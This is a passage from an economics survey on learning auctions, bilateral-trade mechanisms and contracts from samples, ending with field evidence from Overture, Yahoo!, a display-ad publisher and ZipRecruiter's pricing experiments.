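Albert and colleagues showed that the seller can protect itself by reducing every payment by a safety margin. If it lowers both payments by 0.2, both types still take part as long as the estimated chances are off by at most 5 percentage points. The seller loses at most 0.4 compared with full extraction, so it earns at least 1.27. With c = 0.01, the same margin covers errors of only 0.2 percentage points. The seller needs about 75 observations per type to reduce the typical sampling error to 5 points, but about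 62,500 to reduce it to 0.2 points.

No fixed number of samples is enough if the correlation may be arbitrarily weak. In another example from the paper, the bidder has ten possible values, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024, and each value is half as likely as the one before it, except that the last two are equally likely. Posting any of these values as the price earns 2 on average, while a seller who knows the exact correlation can earn 11, the bidder's average value. But any mechanism that uses a finite number of samples earns barely more than 2 under some distributions close to independence.

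The seller can't avoid this by offering a different huge bet for each possible distribution. A bet that is fair under one distribution would be very profitable for a bidder under another, and that bidder would claim the first was the true one. This limits the size of the bets, and the seller can extract little with small bets when the signal is almost uninformative.

### Putting samples into the payments

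The result is very different if the seller knows that the true distribution is one of a finite list. Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling*, proved that the seller can then extract the full surplus with

(number of distributions) − (dimension of the space they span) + 1

samples, provided that each distribution meets Crémer and McLean's condition. If the distributions are linearly independent, one sample is enough. The bound is tight in the worst case.

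One sample can't reliably identify the true distribution, but the method doesn't need it to. Suppose the seller knows that either the table above is correct or its two signal columns should be swapped. The seller draws one past bidder's value and signal, and calls the sample "normal" if a value of 3 came with a high signal or a value of 1 came with a low signal, and "reversed" otherwise. The sample is normal with probability 75% if the table is correct and 25% if the columns should be swapped.

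If the seller simply trusts the sample, it will use the wrong bet a quarter of the time. A bidder with value 1 then expects to pay 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 3 = 1.5, and stays away. Instead, the seller can use these payments:

| | Low signal | High signal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sample | Receives 2 | Pays 6 |
| Reversed sample | Pays 6 | Receives 2 |

Under either distribution, a bidder with value 3 pays 6 with probability 5/8 and receives 2 otherwise, so it expects to pay 3. A bidder with value 1 pays 6 with probability 3/8 and receives 2 otherwise, so it expects to pay 1. The bets are larger than before because they must offset the sample's unreliability. The bidder must agree to take part before seeing the sample.

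Fu and colleagues conclude that full extraction may look implausible mainly because it assumes that bidders know the distribution exactly and will accept any bet that is fair on average, rather than because the seller needs precise knowledge. Albert and colleagues reply that the finite result is too optimistic because a real seller faces infinitely many possible distributions. Their objection seems right for a seller who estimates the correlation from data, since the estimate always leaves a continuous range of possibilities.

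A seller can still use posted prices when buyers' values are correlated. *Sample Complexity of Posted Pricing for a Single Item* (2024) notes that no amount of data is enough to learn the optimal policy for buyers whose values are arbitrarily correlated, but about n/ε² samples are enough to learn the best posted prices for n buyers.

### Trade between a buyer and a seller

In bilateral trade, the seller is also an agent, with a private cost s of giving up the item, while the buyer has a private value b for it. The designer is a platform that decides whether they trade and at what prices. If they trade, the gains from trade are b − s. A mechanism is budget balanced if the platform doesn't pay the seller more than it collects from the buyer. The results on gains from trade below require budget balance only on average.

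Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no budget-balanced mechanism can complete every worthwhile trade while getting both sides to take part willingly and tell the truth. Suppose the buyer's value b and the seller's cost s are independent and uniform on [0,1]. Trading whenever b is above s would produce average gains of 1/6. To keep both sides honest, the platform would have to charge the buyer s and pay the seller b, so it would lose 1/6 on average.

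The best feasible mechanism, whose outcome economists call second-best, allows a trade only if b is at least s + 1/4. The buyer pays s + 1/4 and the seller receives b − 1/4. The platform's profits on trades with small gains offset its losses on trades with large gains. Average gains are 9/64, about 84% of 1/6.

A mechanism that breaks even on the samples may lose money under the true distribution, so a platform that learns from data must consider feasibility as well as performance. Shi, Liu and Wan (2026), in *Sample Complexity of the Second-Best Bilateral Trade*, solve this by requiring a small profit on the samples. In the uniform example, raising the required gap from 0.25 to 0.26 gives the platform an average profit of about 0.0037 and reduces the gains from trade by only about 0.0019.

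Shi and colleagues (August 2026) proved these rates, up to logarithmic factors, for independent values and costs. SB stands for the second-best gains from trade.

| Distributions | Guarantee | Samples from each side |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, on [0,h] | Within ε of SB | h²/ε² |
| Regular, on [0,h] | At least (1 − α) · SB | h/(SB · α²) |
| MHR, with a regular seller | At least (1 − α) · SB | (average value + average cost)/(SB · α²) |

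The platform can compute the mechanism for the first row in polynomial time by solving a linear program.

When a seller prices an item for one buyer with a regular distribution, the number of samples needed to guarantee a given percentage of the optimal revenue doesn't depend on how large that revenue is. In bilateral trade, the number grows as the gains from trade shrink. Suppose worthwhile trades are possible only with probability p. A mistake about those trades loses the same percentage of the gains however small p is, but only a share p of the samples contains evidence about them. For h = 1 and α = 0.1, the rate gives about 700 samples in the uniform example and 10,000 if the second-best gains are 0.01, ignoring constants.

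### When the platform sees only whether they traded

Many platforms don't see agents' values and costs. In *The Sample Complexity of Uniform Approximation for Multi-Dimensional CDFs and Fixed-Price Mechanisms* (February 2026), Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi study a platform that offers one price to each agent and sees only whether a trade takes place. If there is no trade, the platform can't tell who refused.

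With a buyer and a seller, testing every pair of prices on a grid of width ε takes about ε^(−4) rounds, because there are ε^(−2) pairs and each needs about ε^(−2) tests. Castiglioni and colleagues reduced this to about ε^(−3), the same rate as for a single buyer with an arbitrary distribution. The platform divides the square of possible values and costs into rectangles and subdivides only those that contain enough probability. Total probability is 1, so at most 1/ε separate rectangles can each have probability ε or more, however fine the grid is.

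The result also covers markets with more buyers and sellers, where a trade requires everyone to accept. The number of agents appears only in the exponent of a logarithmic factor, but this factor becomes large as agents are added. The method works for any objective that depends only on the prices when a trade occurs, such as the platform's revenue. It doesn't cover gains from trade, because these depend on values and costs that the platform never observes.

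A platform that tests for ε^(−3) rounds and then loses ε in each remaining round has regret of about T^(3/4) over T rounds, or about 32,000 over a million rounds. This improves on a standard bandit procedure when there are three or more agents, but not when there is just one buyer and one seller.

### Learning despite unbounded pseudo-dimension

A broker's profit is the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (Di Gregorio, Dütting and colleagues, 2025) studies a broker that meets a new buyer and seller in each round and sees both bids. The paper compares the broker's profit with that of the best truthful mechanism of any kind. The buyer's value and the seller's cost lie between 0 and 1 and may be correlated.

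A truthful mechanism is defined by the region of pairs (s, b), the seller's cost and the buyer's value, at which trade happens. Lowering the cost or raising the value of a pair in the region keeps it in the region. When trade happens, the buyer pays the lowest value at which it would still trade, and the seller receives the highest cost at which it would still trade.

This class has unbounded pseudo-dimension, which means that on some arbitrarily large sets of pairs it can produce every pattern of met and missed profit targets. Suppose the buyer's value is always s + 1/2, where the seller's cost s is uniform on [0,1/2]. A pair with a higher value also has a higher cost, so including one pair in the region never forces the broker to include another. The broker can therefore include or exclude each pair separately, and earns 1/2 from every pair it includes.

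Uniform convergence fails as a result. A region that excludes only the sampled pairs earns nothing on them but 1/2 on almost every new pair. Overfitting is also possible, because the smallest region that contains all the sampled pairs earns 1/2 on each of them and nothing on almost every new pair.

The broker can avoid the problem by simplifying the mechanism that does best on the samples. Di Gregorio and colleagues showed that any region can be replaced by one that has only about 1/ε straight segments in its boundary and earns at most ε less on average. In the example, a staircase with 50 steps covers every pair and earns 0.49 from each, whether or not the broker has seen it. In general, the broker has to use the data to place the steps, because any grid fixed in advance can miss profitable differences between pairs that lie very close together.

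With t samples, the logarithm of the number of simplified regions to consider is about (log t)/ε. The usual argument for finite classes then gives an estimation error of about √(1/(εt)), ignoring logarithms. Setting ε to about t^(−1/3) balances this error against the loss of ε from simplification, which gives a total error of about t^(−1/3) and regret of about T^(2/3).

To improve on this, Di Gregorio and colleagues use chaining, which starts with the simplest regions, those corresponding to fixed prices, and refines the boundary in stages. Each stage roughly doubles the logarithm of the number of regions but halves the largest possible change in profit. The error from stage h is therefore about √(2^h/t)/2^h = 1/√(2^h · t), and these errors add up to a constant times 1/√t.

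This calculation assumes that no refinement changes the profit from any pair by much, but a refinement can exclude a profitable pair and lose its whole profit. If a refinement does this to many sampled pairs, the resulting mechanism can't be the best one on the samples. The proof can ignore that mechanism and everything that follows from it, because the estimates only have to be accurate for mechanisms that could be the best.

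Ignoring constants and logarithms, the broker's regret is then about √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds. No algorithm can do substantially better. About 1/ε² samples are enough to find a mechanism whose expected profit is within ε of the best. The broker can also compute its mechanism in polynomial time.

The pairs must come from one fixed distribution. If an adversary can choose them in advance, the best region may depend on differences too small for the broker to find in time. Di Gregorio and colleagues proved that no algorithm can then guarantee more than two thirds of the best mechanism's profit with regret that grows more slowly than T.

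## Can a designer learn to pay for effort it cannot see?

A seller can see whether a buyer buys, but not how much the buyer values the good. A principal who pays for work often can't see even what the agent does. For example, a firm knows whether its salesperson closed a deal but not how hard they tried, so it can only tie pay to the outcome.

A contract sets a payment for each possible outcome, and the agent then chooses an action that the principal never observes. The agent's type determines what each action costs the agent and how likely it is to lead to each outcome. Payments can't be negative, so the principal can't fine the agent for a bad outcome. If the principal knows the type, it can find the cheapest payments that make the agent choose each action, and then pick the most profitable action. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen,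 2026) describes how to do this with one linear program per action.

### How a change of action makes profit jump

Suppose a closed deal is worth 1 to the firm and a failed one is worth nothing. The salesperson closes 80% of deals with effort, which costs them 0.1 per deal, and 40% without. Under a linear contract, the firm pays the salesperson a fixed share α of the output. The salesperson gains an average of 0.8α − 0.1 per deal with effort and 0.4α without, so they do at least as well with effort when α is at least 0.25.

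| Share α | Salesperson's choice | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effort | 0.40 |
| 0.24 | No effort | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | Effort | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | Effort | 0.56 |

The best share is right at the edge of the jump, assuming, as most of the literature does, that an indifferent agent chooses the action the principal prefers.

Revenue from a buyer with a fixed value jumps in a similar way, but the seller learns at once from a refusal that the price was too high. The firm cannot tell from one closed deal whether the salesperson made an effort. It needs about 25 deals at the same share to distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 40% with reasonable confidence. A far more important difference is that a price is a single number, while a contract can set a different payment for every outcome.

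### Learning a linear contract

In *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022) study a principal who meets a new agent in each round. The agents' types come from a fixed, unknown distribution, and the principal sees only the outcomes. Regret is measured against the best fixed contract, given how agents would have responded to it. Agents care only about the current round, so no agent shirks in one round to get a larger share later.

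With linear contracts, a principal who sets the agent's share slightly too high loses little. A larger share makes output worth more to the agent and leaves the cost of effort unchanged, so the agent never switches to an action with lower expected output. If outputs are at most 1, setting the share ε too high loses the principal at most ε. The principal can therefore test an evenly spaced grid of shares, as a seller tests a grid of prices. Regret is then of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, however many outcomes and actions there are. Zhu and colleagues proved that no procedure can do substantially better.

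Their lower bound uses agents with about T^(1/3) possible actions. If an agent has one fixed type and only n actions, the profit curve has at most n straight pieces, and profit always jumps upwards from one piece to the next. *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) uses this to reduce regret to about √(nT) when n is at most T^(1/3). The procedure looks for large jumps, discards clearly unprofitable shares, and then looks for jumps half as large. With five actions and a million rounds, regret is about 2,200 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

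### What a linear contract gives up

These guarantees compare the principal only with the best linear contract. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, an agent's work can be worth 0, 1 or 7 to the principal:

| Action | Cost | Worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate effort | 1 | 0% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| High effort | 2 | 0% | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The best linear contract earns the principal 3 on average, but the principal can earn 3.5 by paying 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing otherwise. This outcome is the best evidence of high effort, so the principal saves money by paying only for it.

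When the agent has n possible actions, the best linear contract may earn the principal as little as 1/n of what the optimal contract would. But Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that a linear contract gives the best worst-case guarantee when the principal knows only some of the actions available to the agent.

### Why several payments are harder to learn

The optimal contract in this example leaves the agent indifferent between moderate and high effort, so paying slightly more or slightly less can greatly reduce profit. If the principal pays 2.99 instead of 3 for the best outcome, the agent switches to moderate effort and profit falls from 3.5 to about 2.5. If the principal pays the full 3 but adds 0.01 for the outcome worth 1, the agent also switches, and profit falls by about the same amount.

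Zhu and colleagues found that the principal can still safely move payments in one direction, towards its own value for each outcome. If it moves every payment a fraction *a* of the way, the agent receives its old payment plus a fraction *a* of what would have been the principal's profit. The agent will therefore switch only to an action that would have earned the principal at least as much under the old contract, so the principal keeps at least a fraction 1 − *a* of its profit. In the example, *a* = 0.1 gives payments of 0, 0.1 and 3.4 and a profit of 3.15, exactly 90% of 3.5.

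The principal doesn't know the best contract, so its grid must include a contract that lies in nearly the safe direction from every possible one. If a payment is off to the side by r, the loss can be of order *a* + r/*a*. To lose at most about ε, the principal needs *a* to be about ε and r to be about ε². Linear contracts avoid sideways errors because they all lie on one line that leads to the principal's values. With m outcomes, the principal needs about ε^(−(2m−1)) contracts, and regret is about

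T^(1 − 1/(2m+1)).

### The cost of each extra outcome

In September 2026, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, found the exact rate for payments between 0 and 1. With a fixed number m ≥ 2 of outcomes, the smallest achievable worst-case regret is of order

T^(m/(m+1)),

up to logarithmic factors. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

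| Outcomes | Regret | Loss over a million rounds | Rounds for an average loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | T^(10/11) | 285,000 | 100 billion |

Their procedure needs a smaller grid because adding the same amount to every payment does not change the agent's incentives. The principal can therefore search only contracts with at least one payment of zero, which leaves m − 1 payment differences to learn.

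Ai and colleagues also replace the grid of payments with a grid of sums, adding each outcome's probability to its payment difference. In the sales example, a share of 0.249 gives 0.249 + 0.4 = 0.649, while a share of 0.25 gives 0.25 + 0.8 = 1.05. The two contracts have almost the same payment but very different sums. Contracts with nearly equal sums always earn nearly the same profit, because payments and outcomes tend to move together, so their changes can't cancel out in the sum.

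The firm can search for the share that gives a sum of 1.05. After each deal, it adds the share to the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). It raises the share if this total is below the target of 1.05 and lowers it if the total is above, in ever smaller steps. If the share slips below 0.25, the totals fall far short of 1.05 on average, and the share soon rises again. If the share is slightly too high, it drifts down slowly. The firm therefore spends most rounds on the profitable side of the jump. It runs one search for each target on the grid, and a bandit algorithm decides which search to continue in each round.

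Ai and colleagues prove the lower bound by constructing an agent with very many actions, each attractive only under a narrow range of contracts. One action takes slightly less effort than the pattern of the others would predict, which makes one range about ε more profitable for the principal. There are about ε^(−(m−1)) ranges, and the principal must try each one about 1/ε² times to check it, so it needs about ε^(−(m+1)) rounds. Zhu and colleagues had published a similar bound, but Ai and colleagues show that the earlier proof fails for more than two outcomes. Their own construction needs only one type of agent, so the difficulty doesn't come from differences between agents.

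A firm that divides its performance ratings into finer categories may be able to write a better contract, but will take longer to find it. In the example with outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7, the general contract earns 1/14 more per round than the linear one, with values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If we ignore constants and compare only the rates, a general contract with three outcomes is worth learning after about 2,000 rounds. With ten outcomes and the same gain, it would take about 4 trillion. The constants make this worse. For ten outcomes and a million rounds, the grid of Ai and colleagues would have tens of trillions of targets, so their result describes how regret grows but is not a usable method.

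### Restrictions that make learning easier

The hard examples require an enormous number of actions, so one remedy is to assume that the agent has few. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Contracts*, showed that the principal can then find a nearly optimal contract in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of outcomes, m, with regret of order T^(4/5) over T rounds. But the regret bound also includes a factor of m^n, where n is the number of actions. With ten outcomes and two actions this factor is 100, so the bound is uninformative until there are more than 10 billion rounds.

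A designer can also assume that costlier effort leads to better outcomes, with diminishing returns. *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (2024) proves that a polynomial number of rounds is enough in this case. But the regret grows as T^(20/21), which improves on the general rate only when there are more than 20 outcomes.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2025), in *Single-dimensional Contract Design*, instead restrict the type by assuming that agents differ only in their cost per unit of effort. The principal knows how much effort each action takes and what it produces. Agents with similar costs have similar incentives, so the principal can group the possible costs into narrow bands, calculate what any contract would earn from each band, and learn only how common each band is. Regret is then of order T^(3/4), times a polynomial in the numbers of actions and outcomes.

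This method fails if many agents have almost exactly the same cost, because a small error in estimating that cost would make its predictions wrong for all of them at once. Bernasconi and colleagues therefore assume the distribution of costs has a bounded density. Their algorithm is also slow, and they show that a fast one almost certainly does not exist.

### Two actions

*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) drops the density assumption for agents with only two actions. In one example, a firm pays a provider to train a classifier. The provider can label a lot of data carefully or use a low-effort baseline, and the firm sees only the classifier's accuracy.

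The provider compares the extra cost of high effort with how much more it expects to be paid for it. The contract affects the provider's choice only through this gap in expected pay, so for each gap the firm can use the cheapest contract that produces it. The firm then only has to search over the size of the gap, however many outcomes there are.

A small increase in the gap can be very expensive, so an evenly spaced grid of gaps may miss good contracts. Poiani and colleagues instead space the contracts so that each costs ε more than the last. This takes about 1/ε contracts and gives regret of order T^(2/3), even if the types arrive in an arbitrary order. They prove that no procedure can improve on this rate.

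If every agent has the same hidden type, regret falls to about √T. The principal finds the cost of effort by binary search, offering each test contract many times because single outcomes are unreliable. Let D be the distance between the outcome distributions of the two actions. A test takes about 1/D² rounds, and a wrong contract loses the principal at most about D per round, so each test adds at most about 1/D to regret. If D is below 1/√T, the principal pays nothing throughout and loses at most about √T.

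After the search, a small error in the estimated cost could still put the contract on the wrong side of the jump. Suppose the firm in the sales example estimates the cost of effort at 0.099 instead of 0.1. It would offer a share of 0.2475, get no effort, and earn 0.30. It can add a safety margin by moving part of the way towards giving away all the output, which is the safe direction of Zhu and colleagues. If it moves 3% of the way, it offers about 0.27 and earns 0.58. With an error of ε in the cost, a firm that moves a fraction *a* of the way loses at most about *a* + ε/*a*, and this bound is smallest when *a* is √ε.

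A seller whose buyers all have the same fixed value has regret of only about log log T, far less than √T. Poiani and colleagues cite a result by Dütting and others that linear contracts can be learned with the same regret if the principal sees its expected profit from each contract instead of one random outcome. Noise in the outcomes therefore seems to account for most of the difference between log log T and √T.

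### Studying a sample of agents first

A principal may be able to study some agents in detail before it chooses a contract. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, proved in January 2026 that the share with the highest profit on the sample is then within ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of agents of order

ln(1/δ)/ε².

The principal would need as many agents, up to a constant factor, to estimate the profit from one fixed share. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions or outcomes, because expected output always rises with the share, which limits how irregular the profit curves can be. Earlier bounds in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) had an extra term that grew with ln(1/ε) or with the logarithm of the number of actions. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 300 agents if its constant is ignored and 3 million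 with the constant from the proof, which Høgsgaard did not try to reduce.

The result assumes much richer data than the online results do. The principal must be able to calculate what it would have earned from the sampled agents under any share, much as a seller with value samples can calculate the revenue from any price. Knowing every sampled agent's costs and chances of success would be enough, but Høgsgaard requires only the average profit over the sample for each share, and the procedure uses this average for only about 1/ε shares. In Høgsgaard's example, a music platform could run a pilot with a small group of musicians. To get the required data, it would have to try each royalty rate on the same musicians for long enough to average out luck, and trust them not to hold back work in the hope of a higher rate.

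Rich data helps even more with general contracts. Poiani and colleagues report that a principal who learns each agent's type after the round can keep regret to about √(mT) over T rounds with m outcomes. With ten outcomes, reducing the average loss per round to 0.1 takes about 1,000 rounds, compared with 100 billion for a principal who sees only outcomes. So the nearly linear regret in the outcome-only case comes from what the principal can't observe, not from the number of possible contracts.

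### Agents who respond only approximately

Nearly all these results assume that agents choose their best action exactly. Optimal contracts are very sensitive to this assumption because they tend to leave the agent indifferent between two actions. At a share of 0.25, a salesperson who ignores tiny differences in pay may make no effort, which would cut the firm's profit from 0.60 to 0.30.

Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, assume that the agent may choose any action that costs it less than δ compared with its best one, and that it picks the worst of these for the principal. If OPT is the best profit from agents who respond exactly, the principal can still guarantee

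OPT − 2√δ + δ.

It does so by moving its payments towards its own values, as in the safety margin above. For δ = 0.01 the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.19, and Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that it can be nearly this large for some agents with many actions. The loss is much smaller with the salesperson. A share of 0.275 leaves the salesperson 0.01 better off making the effort, and the firm earns 0.58 instead of 0.60.

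The principal can also learn a robust contract from outcomes alone. Regret against the best robust contract is of order T^(1 − 1/(2m+2)), slightly worse than Zhu and colleagues' rate. The method is simpler than theirs because it uses an ordinary grid of payments and the principal doesn't need to know its own values in advance.

However, when the benchmark is the best contract for agents who respond exactly, the bound has an extra term of 2√δ · T, which further learning can't remove. With two outcomes and a million rounds, the exact-response theory gives an average loss of about 0.01 per round, ignoring constants. The extra term adds no more than that per round only if agents lose at most 0.000025 per round through their mistakes.

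## What have experiments with real buyers and bidders found?

The guarantees for learned mechanisms usually assume that bidders are in equilibrium, that buyers appear only once, or that the distribution of types stays the same. Search engines, publishers and a recruitment website have provided data on how well these assumptions hold.

### Bidding cycles in early search advertising

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2006), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, studied bids for 1,000 leading keywords at Overture from June 2002 to June 2003. Overture, a search-advertising company that Yahoo! later bought, generally ran first-price auctions for clicks, and advertisers could change their bids at any time.

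Suppose a click is worth $0.80 to Ann and $0.60 to Bob, and the lowest allowed bid is $0.05. If Bob bids $0.60, Ann takes the top position with $0.61. Bob can't profitably outbid her, so he drops to $0.05 and keeps the second position for much less. Ann then needs only $0.06 to stay on top. Bob answers with $0.07, and they outbid each other a cent at a time until Ann reaches $0.61 and the cycle starts again. Some advertisers used software to adjust their bids automatically. Edelman and Ostrovsky found such cycles for most keywords and most of the year.

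The cycles contradict the assumption that bids come from a one-shot equilibrium. Ann's bid moves between $0.06 and $0.61 while her value stays at $0.80, so a seller who applied the formula for first-price auctions would infer a different value at each stage of the cycle. The method later used on Bing data assumes only that bidders have low regret, so it allows for bids that keep changing.

Cycling can also reduce revenue. With a single advertising position, the price would be at each level between $0.05 and $0.60 for about the same amount of time, averaging about $0.33 per click. A second-price auction with truthful bids would earn $0.60 per click.

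To estimate the loss at Overture, Edelman and Ostrovsky took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value and calculated revenue under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which extends the second-price auction to several positions by charging each advertiser for what its presence costs the others. By this estimate, VCG would have earned about 7% more than Overture did for keywords with at least ten bidders on average, but 34% less for the average keyword in the whole sample. Both estimates of VCG revenue are lower bounds, because an advertiser's value may exceed its highest bid, so we can't tell from the data which auction would have earned more for keywords with few bidders. The comparison also assumes that advertisers would have bid truthfully under VCG, although repeated auctions can have other equilibria.

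By 2005, Google and Yahoo! had moved to auctions based on second prices. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top advertisement for each of ten keywords about every seven minutes for 12 days. On each search engine, half of new top advertisements lasted 14 minutes or less. The least stable keywords count most in this figure, because a keyword whose top advertisement never changes contributes only one observation. Taken separately, seven of the ten keywords had a median of 21 minutes or less on Google, but only three did on Yahoo!. Edelman and Ostrovsky had no bid data for this period and could not rule out technical causes for the changes.

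The evidence is about how advertisers react to rivals. It doesn't show whether they would also lower their bids to influence a seller who uses those bids to set future reserve prices.

### Learned reserve prices at Yahoo!

Yahoo! later ran a large experiment with reserve prices, reported in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023). An earlier version (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) describes the theory and the estimation. In the simplest form of Yahoo!'s auction, the highest bidder gets the top position, the next gets the second, and so on. For each click, an advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser just below. This generalized second-price auction has an equilibrium in which everyone's payoffs are the same as under VCG, although bidding one's value is not an equilibrium. If all bidders' values are drawn from the same regular distribution, the best reserve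 is again the value at which the virtual value is zero.

Reserve prices matter more in auctions for several ad positions than in auctions for a single item. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], the top position gets one click and the second gets 0.7. Without a reserve, both bidders get at least 0.7 clicks free and compete only for the extra 0.3 that the top position gets, so the auction earns 0.3 · 1/3 = 0.1. A reserve of 1/2 raises this to 0.475. With six bidders, the best reserve increases revenue by 45%, compared with less than a third of 1% for a single item.

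Yahoo! had been charging a minimum of 10 cents per click for every keyword. For the experiment, it selected 461,648 keywords with enough bidders and searches, and estimated a distribution for each in four steps:

1. It recorded the average number of bidders, the average bid and the standard deviation of bids over several weeks. It left out the highest bid in each auction, which the theory doesn't pin down.
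2. It assumed that values follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It simulated equilibrium bids for many combinations of the mean, the standard deviation and the number of potential bidders.
3. It chose the combination whose simulated bids best matched the three recorded statistics.
4. It calculated the reserve at which the virtual value is zero.

The median estimate of the best reserve was 20 cents, and a tenth of the estimates were 72 cents or more. Earlier studies of other auctions had also found that sellers set reserves well below the theoretical optimum, which raised the possibility that reserves mattered little in practice. Yahoo! tested this by introducing reserves based on the theory for a randomly selected group of keywords and keeping the old 10-cent reserve for the rest.

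Revenue rose substantially in the group with new reserves. According to the 2009 version, it rose most for keywords with few bidders, a high estimated reserve or many searches. The theory predicts a larger increase when there are few bidders, because the second-highest bid is then often low. It also makes sense that revenue rose more where the estimated reserve was further above 10 cents.

The experiment is a weak test of the assumption that bidders were in equilibrium, because revenue hardly changes near the best reserve. In an example based on a typical keyword, raising the reserve from 10 cents to halfway towards the best reserve of 37 cents captures almost all of the gain in revenue. Ostrovsky and Schwarz note that this calculation influenced the reserves in the experiment. If the best reserve had really been 30 cents, the halfway reserve of 23.5 cents would still have raised revenue.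 The result is therefore stronger evidence for raising the reserves than for the model of bidding used to set them.

Yahoo! also had no bids below its old minimum of 10 cents, which is the problem that Marla and colleagues study. For slightly more than a tenth of the keywords, the estimated best reserve was 10 cents or less, so those estimates relied on the lognormal assumption.

Advertisers often bid on many keywords from one budget. If higher reserves left them with less to spend on keywords with the old reserve, the comparison between the two groups would overstate the gain. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) says that shared budgets and pacing, which spreads a budget over time, can make simple randomized experiments in marketplaces invalid.

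The experiment can't show how advertisers would adapt in the long run. The bids used to estimate the new reserves were placed before those reserves took effect, when advertisers presumably didn't expect their bids to affect reserve prices. If Yahoo! kept re-estimating the reserves, large advertisers might have a reason to bid less.

### Advertisers who respond to a reserve

A reserve can also change bids immediately, even in a second-price auction, where in theory a bidder should bid its value. Choi and Mela (2018), in *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, ran 12 field experiments with a large US publisher that sold advertising space on its websites through such auctions. In each experiment, they took two similar kinds of space and randomly chose one to have a reserve, which they calculated by assuming that advertisers bid truthfully. The other had no reserve.

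Revenue rose by 32% on average, but advertisers also raised their bids. Choi and Mela attribute the higher bids to advertisers' need to reach a minimum number of people. An advertiser that must show its advertisement a million times may bid more than one showing is worth to it if the reserve makes that target harder to reach. They estimate that 19% of advertisers faced a binding target without a reserve, and 32% with one. They calculate that the reserves, which were set on the assumption that advertisers bid truthfully, were 27% too low.

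The published paper, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, puts the initial gain at 35% and estimates that accounting for the targets would add nine percentage points. In a final field experiment, revenue tended to be highest near the reserves recommended by the improved model. The gains are large partly because the publisher started with no reserve.

In first-price auctions, even standard theory predicts that bids will respond to reserves. In *Optimizing Floors in First Price Auctions*, Alcobendas, Diaz and colleagues (2023) describe a system that Yahoo! deployed to set these reserves. They estimate that it raised revenue by 1.3% for display advertisements and 2.5% for video.

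### Personalized prices at ZipRecruiter

Posted prices avoid the problem of interpreting bids. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested them at ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee for finding job candidates. Small firms paid $99 a month. In September 2015, ZipRecruiter quoted each of 7,867 new small-firm customers one of ten prices at random, from $19 to $399. Each quote was a pricing query, and there were nearly 800 buyers for each price.

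Demand fell slowly as the price rose. At $99, 24% of customers bought, compared with 17% at $249 and 11% at $399. An extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so it was charging far too little. But revenue per prospective customer was about $42 at $249 and $44 at $399, with standard errors of $3 to $4, so it is unclear which of those two prices was better.

To set personalized prices, Dubé and Misra used answers that customers had given when registering, such as their state, the type of job and the benefits on offer. They coded these answers as 133 yes-or-no variables and assumed that a customer buys at price p with probability

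e^(a + bp) / (1 + e^(a + bp)),

where a and b depend on the variables. This gives 266 coefficients for the variables, enough to overfit fewer than 8,000 observations. They therefore used the LASSO, a method that penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They refitted the model 100 times with different random weights on the customers, and chose the prices with the highest average revenue across the 100 versions.

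The best single price was $327, with predicted revenue 55% higher than at $99. Personalized prices raised predicted revenue by another 19%, but they ranged from $126 to $6,292, and about a quarter were above $399, the highest price in the experiment. ZipRecruiter capped the personalized prices at $499, which reduced the predicted gain over the single price to 8%.

In a second experiment that autumn, ZipRecruiter tested the prices on about 5,300 new small firms. The table compares the average revenue per prospective customer with the September model's prediction. ZipRecruiter chose $249 as its single price because managers thought customers would accept it more easily than $327.

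| Pricing | Share who bought | Predicted revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | 23% | $25.50 | $22.57 |
| $249 | 15% | $38.37 | $37.79 |
| Personalized, up to $499 | 15% | $41.05 | $41.59 |

The experiment tests whether the distribution of buyers' values is stable enough for a seller to learn from one group and charge another. The distribution was mostly stable over two months, although revenue at $99 fell just below the model's 95% range. The gain from raising the single price is well established. Personalized prices earned 10% more than charging everyone $249, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.069).

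ZipRecruiter's customers could renew every month, so they weren't strictly one-time buyers. Higher prices reduced renewals, but counting four months of revenue hardly changed the ranking of the prices. The company soon raised its price to $249 for all such customers and kept it there for years.

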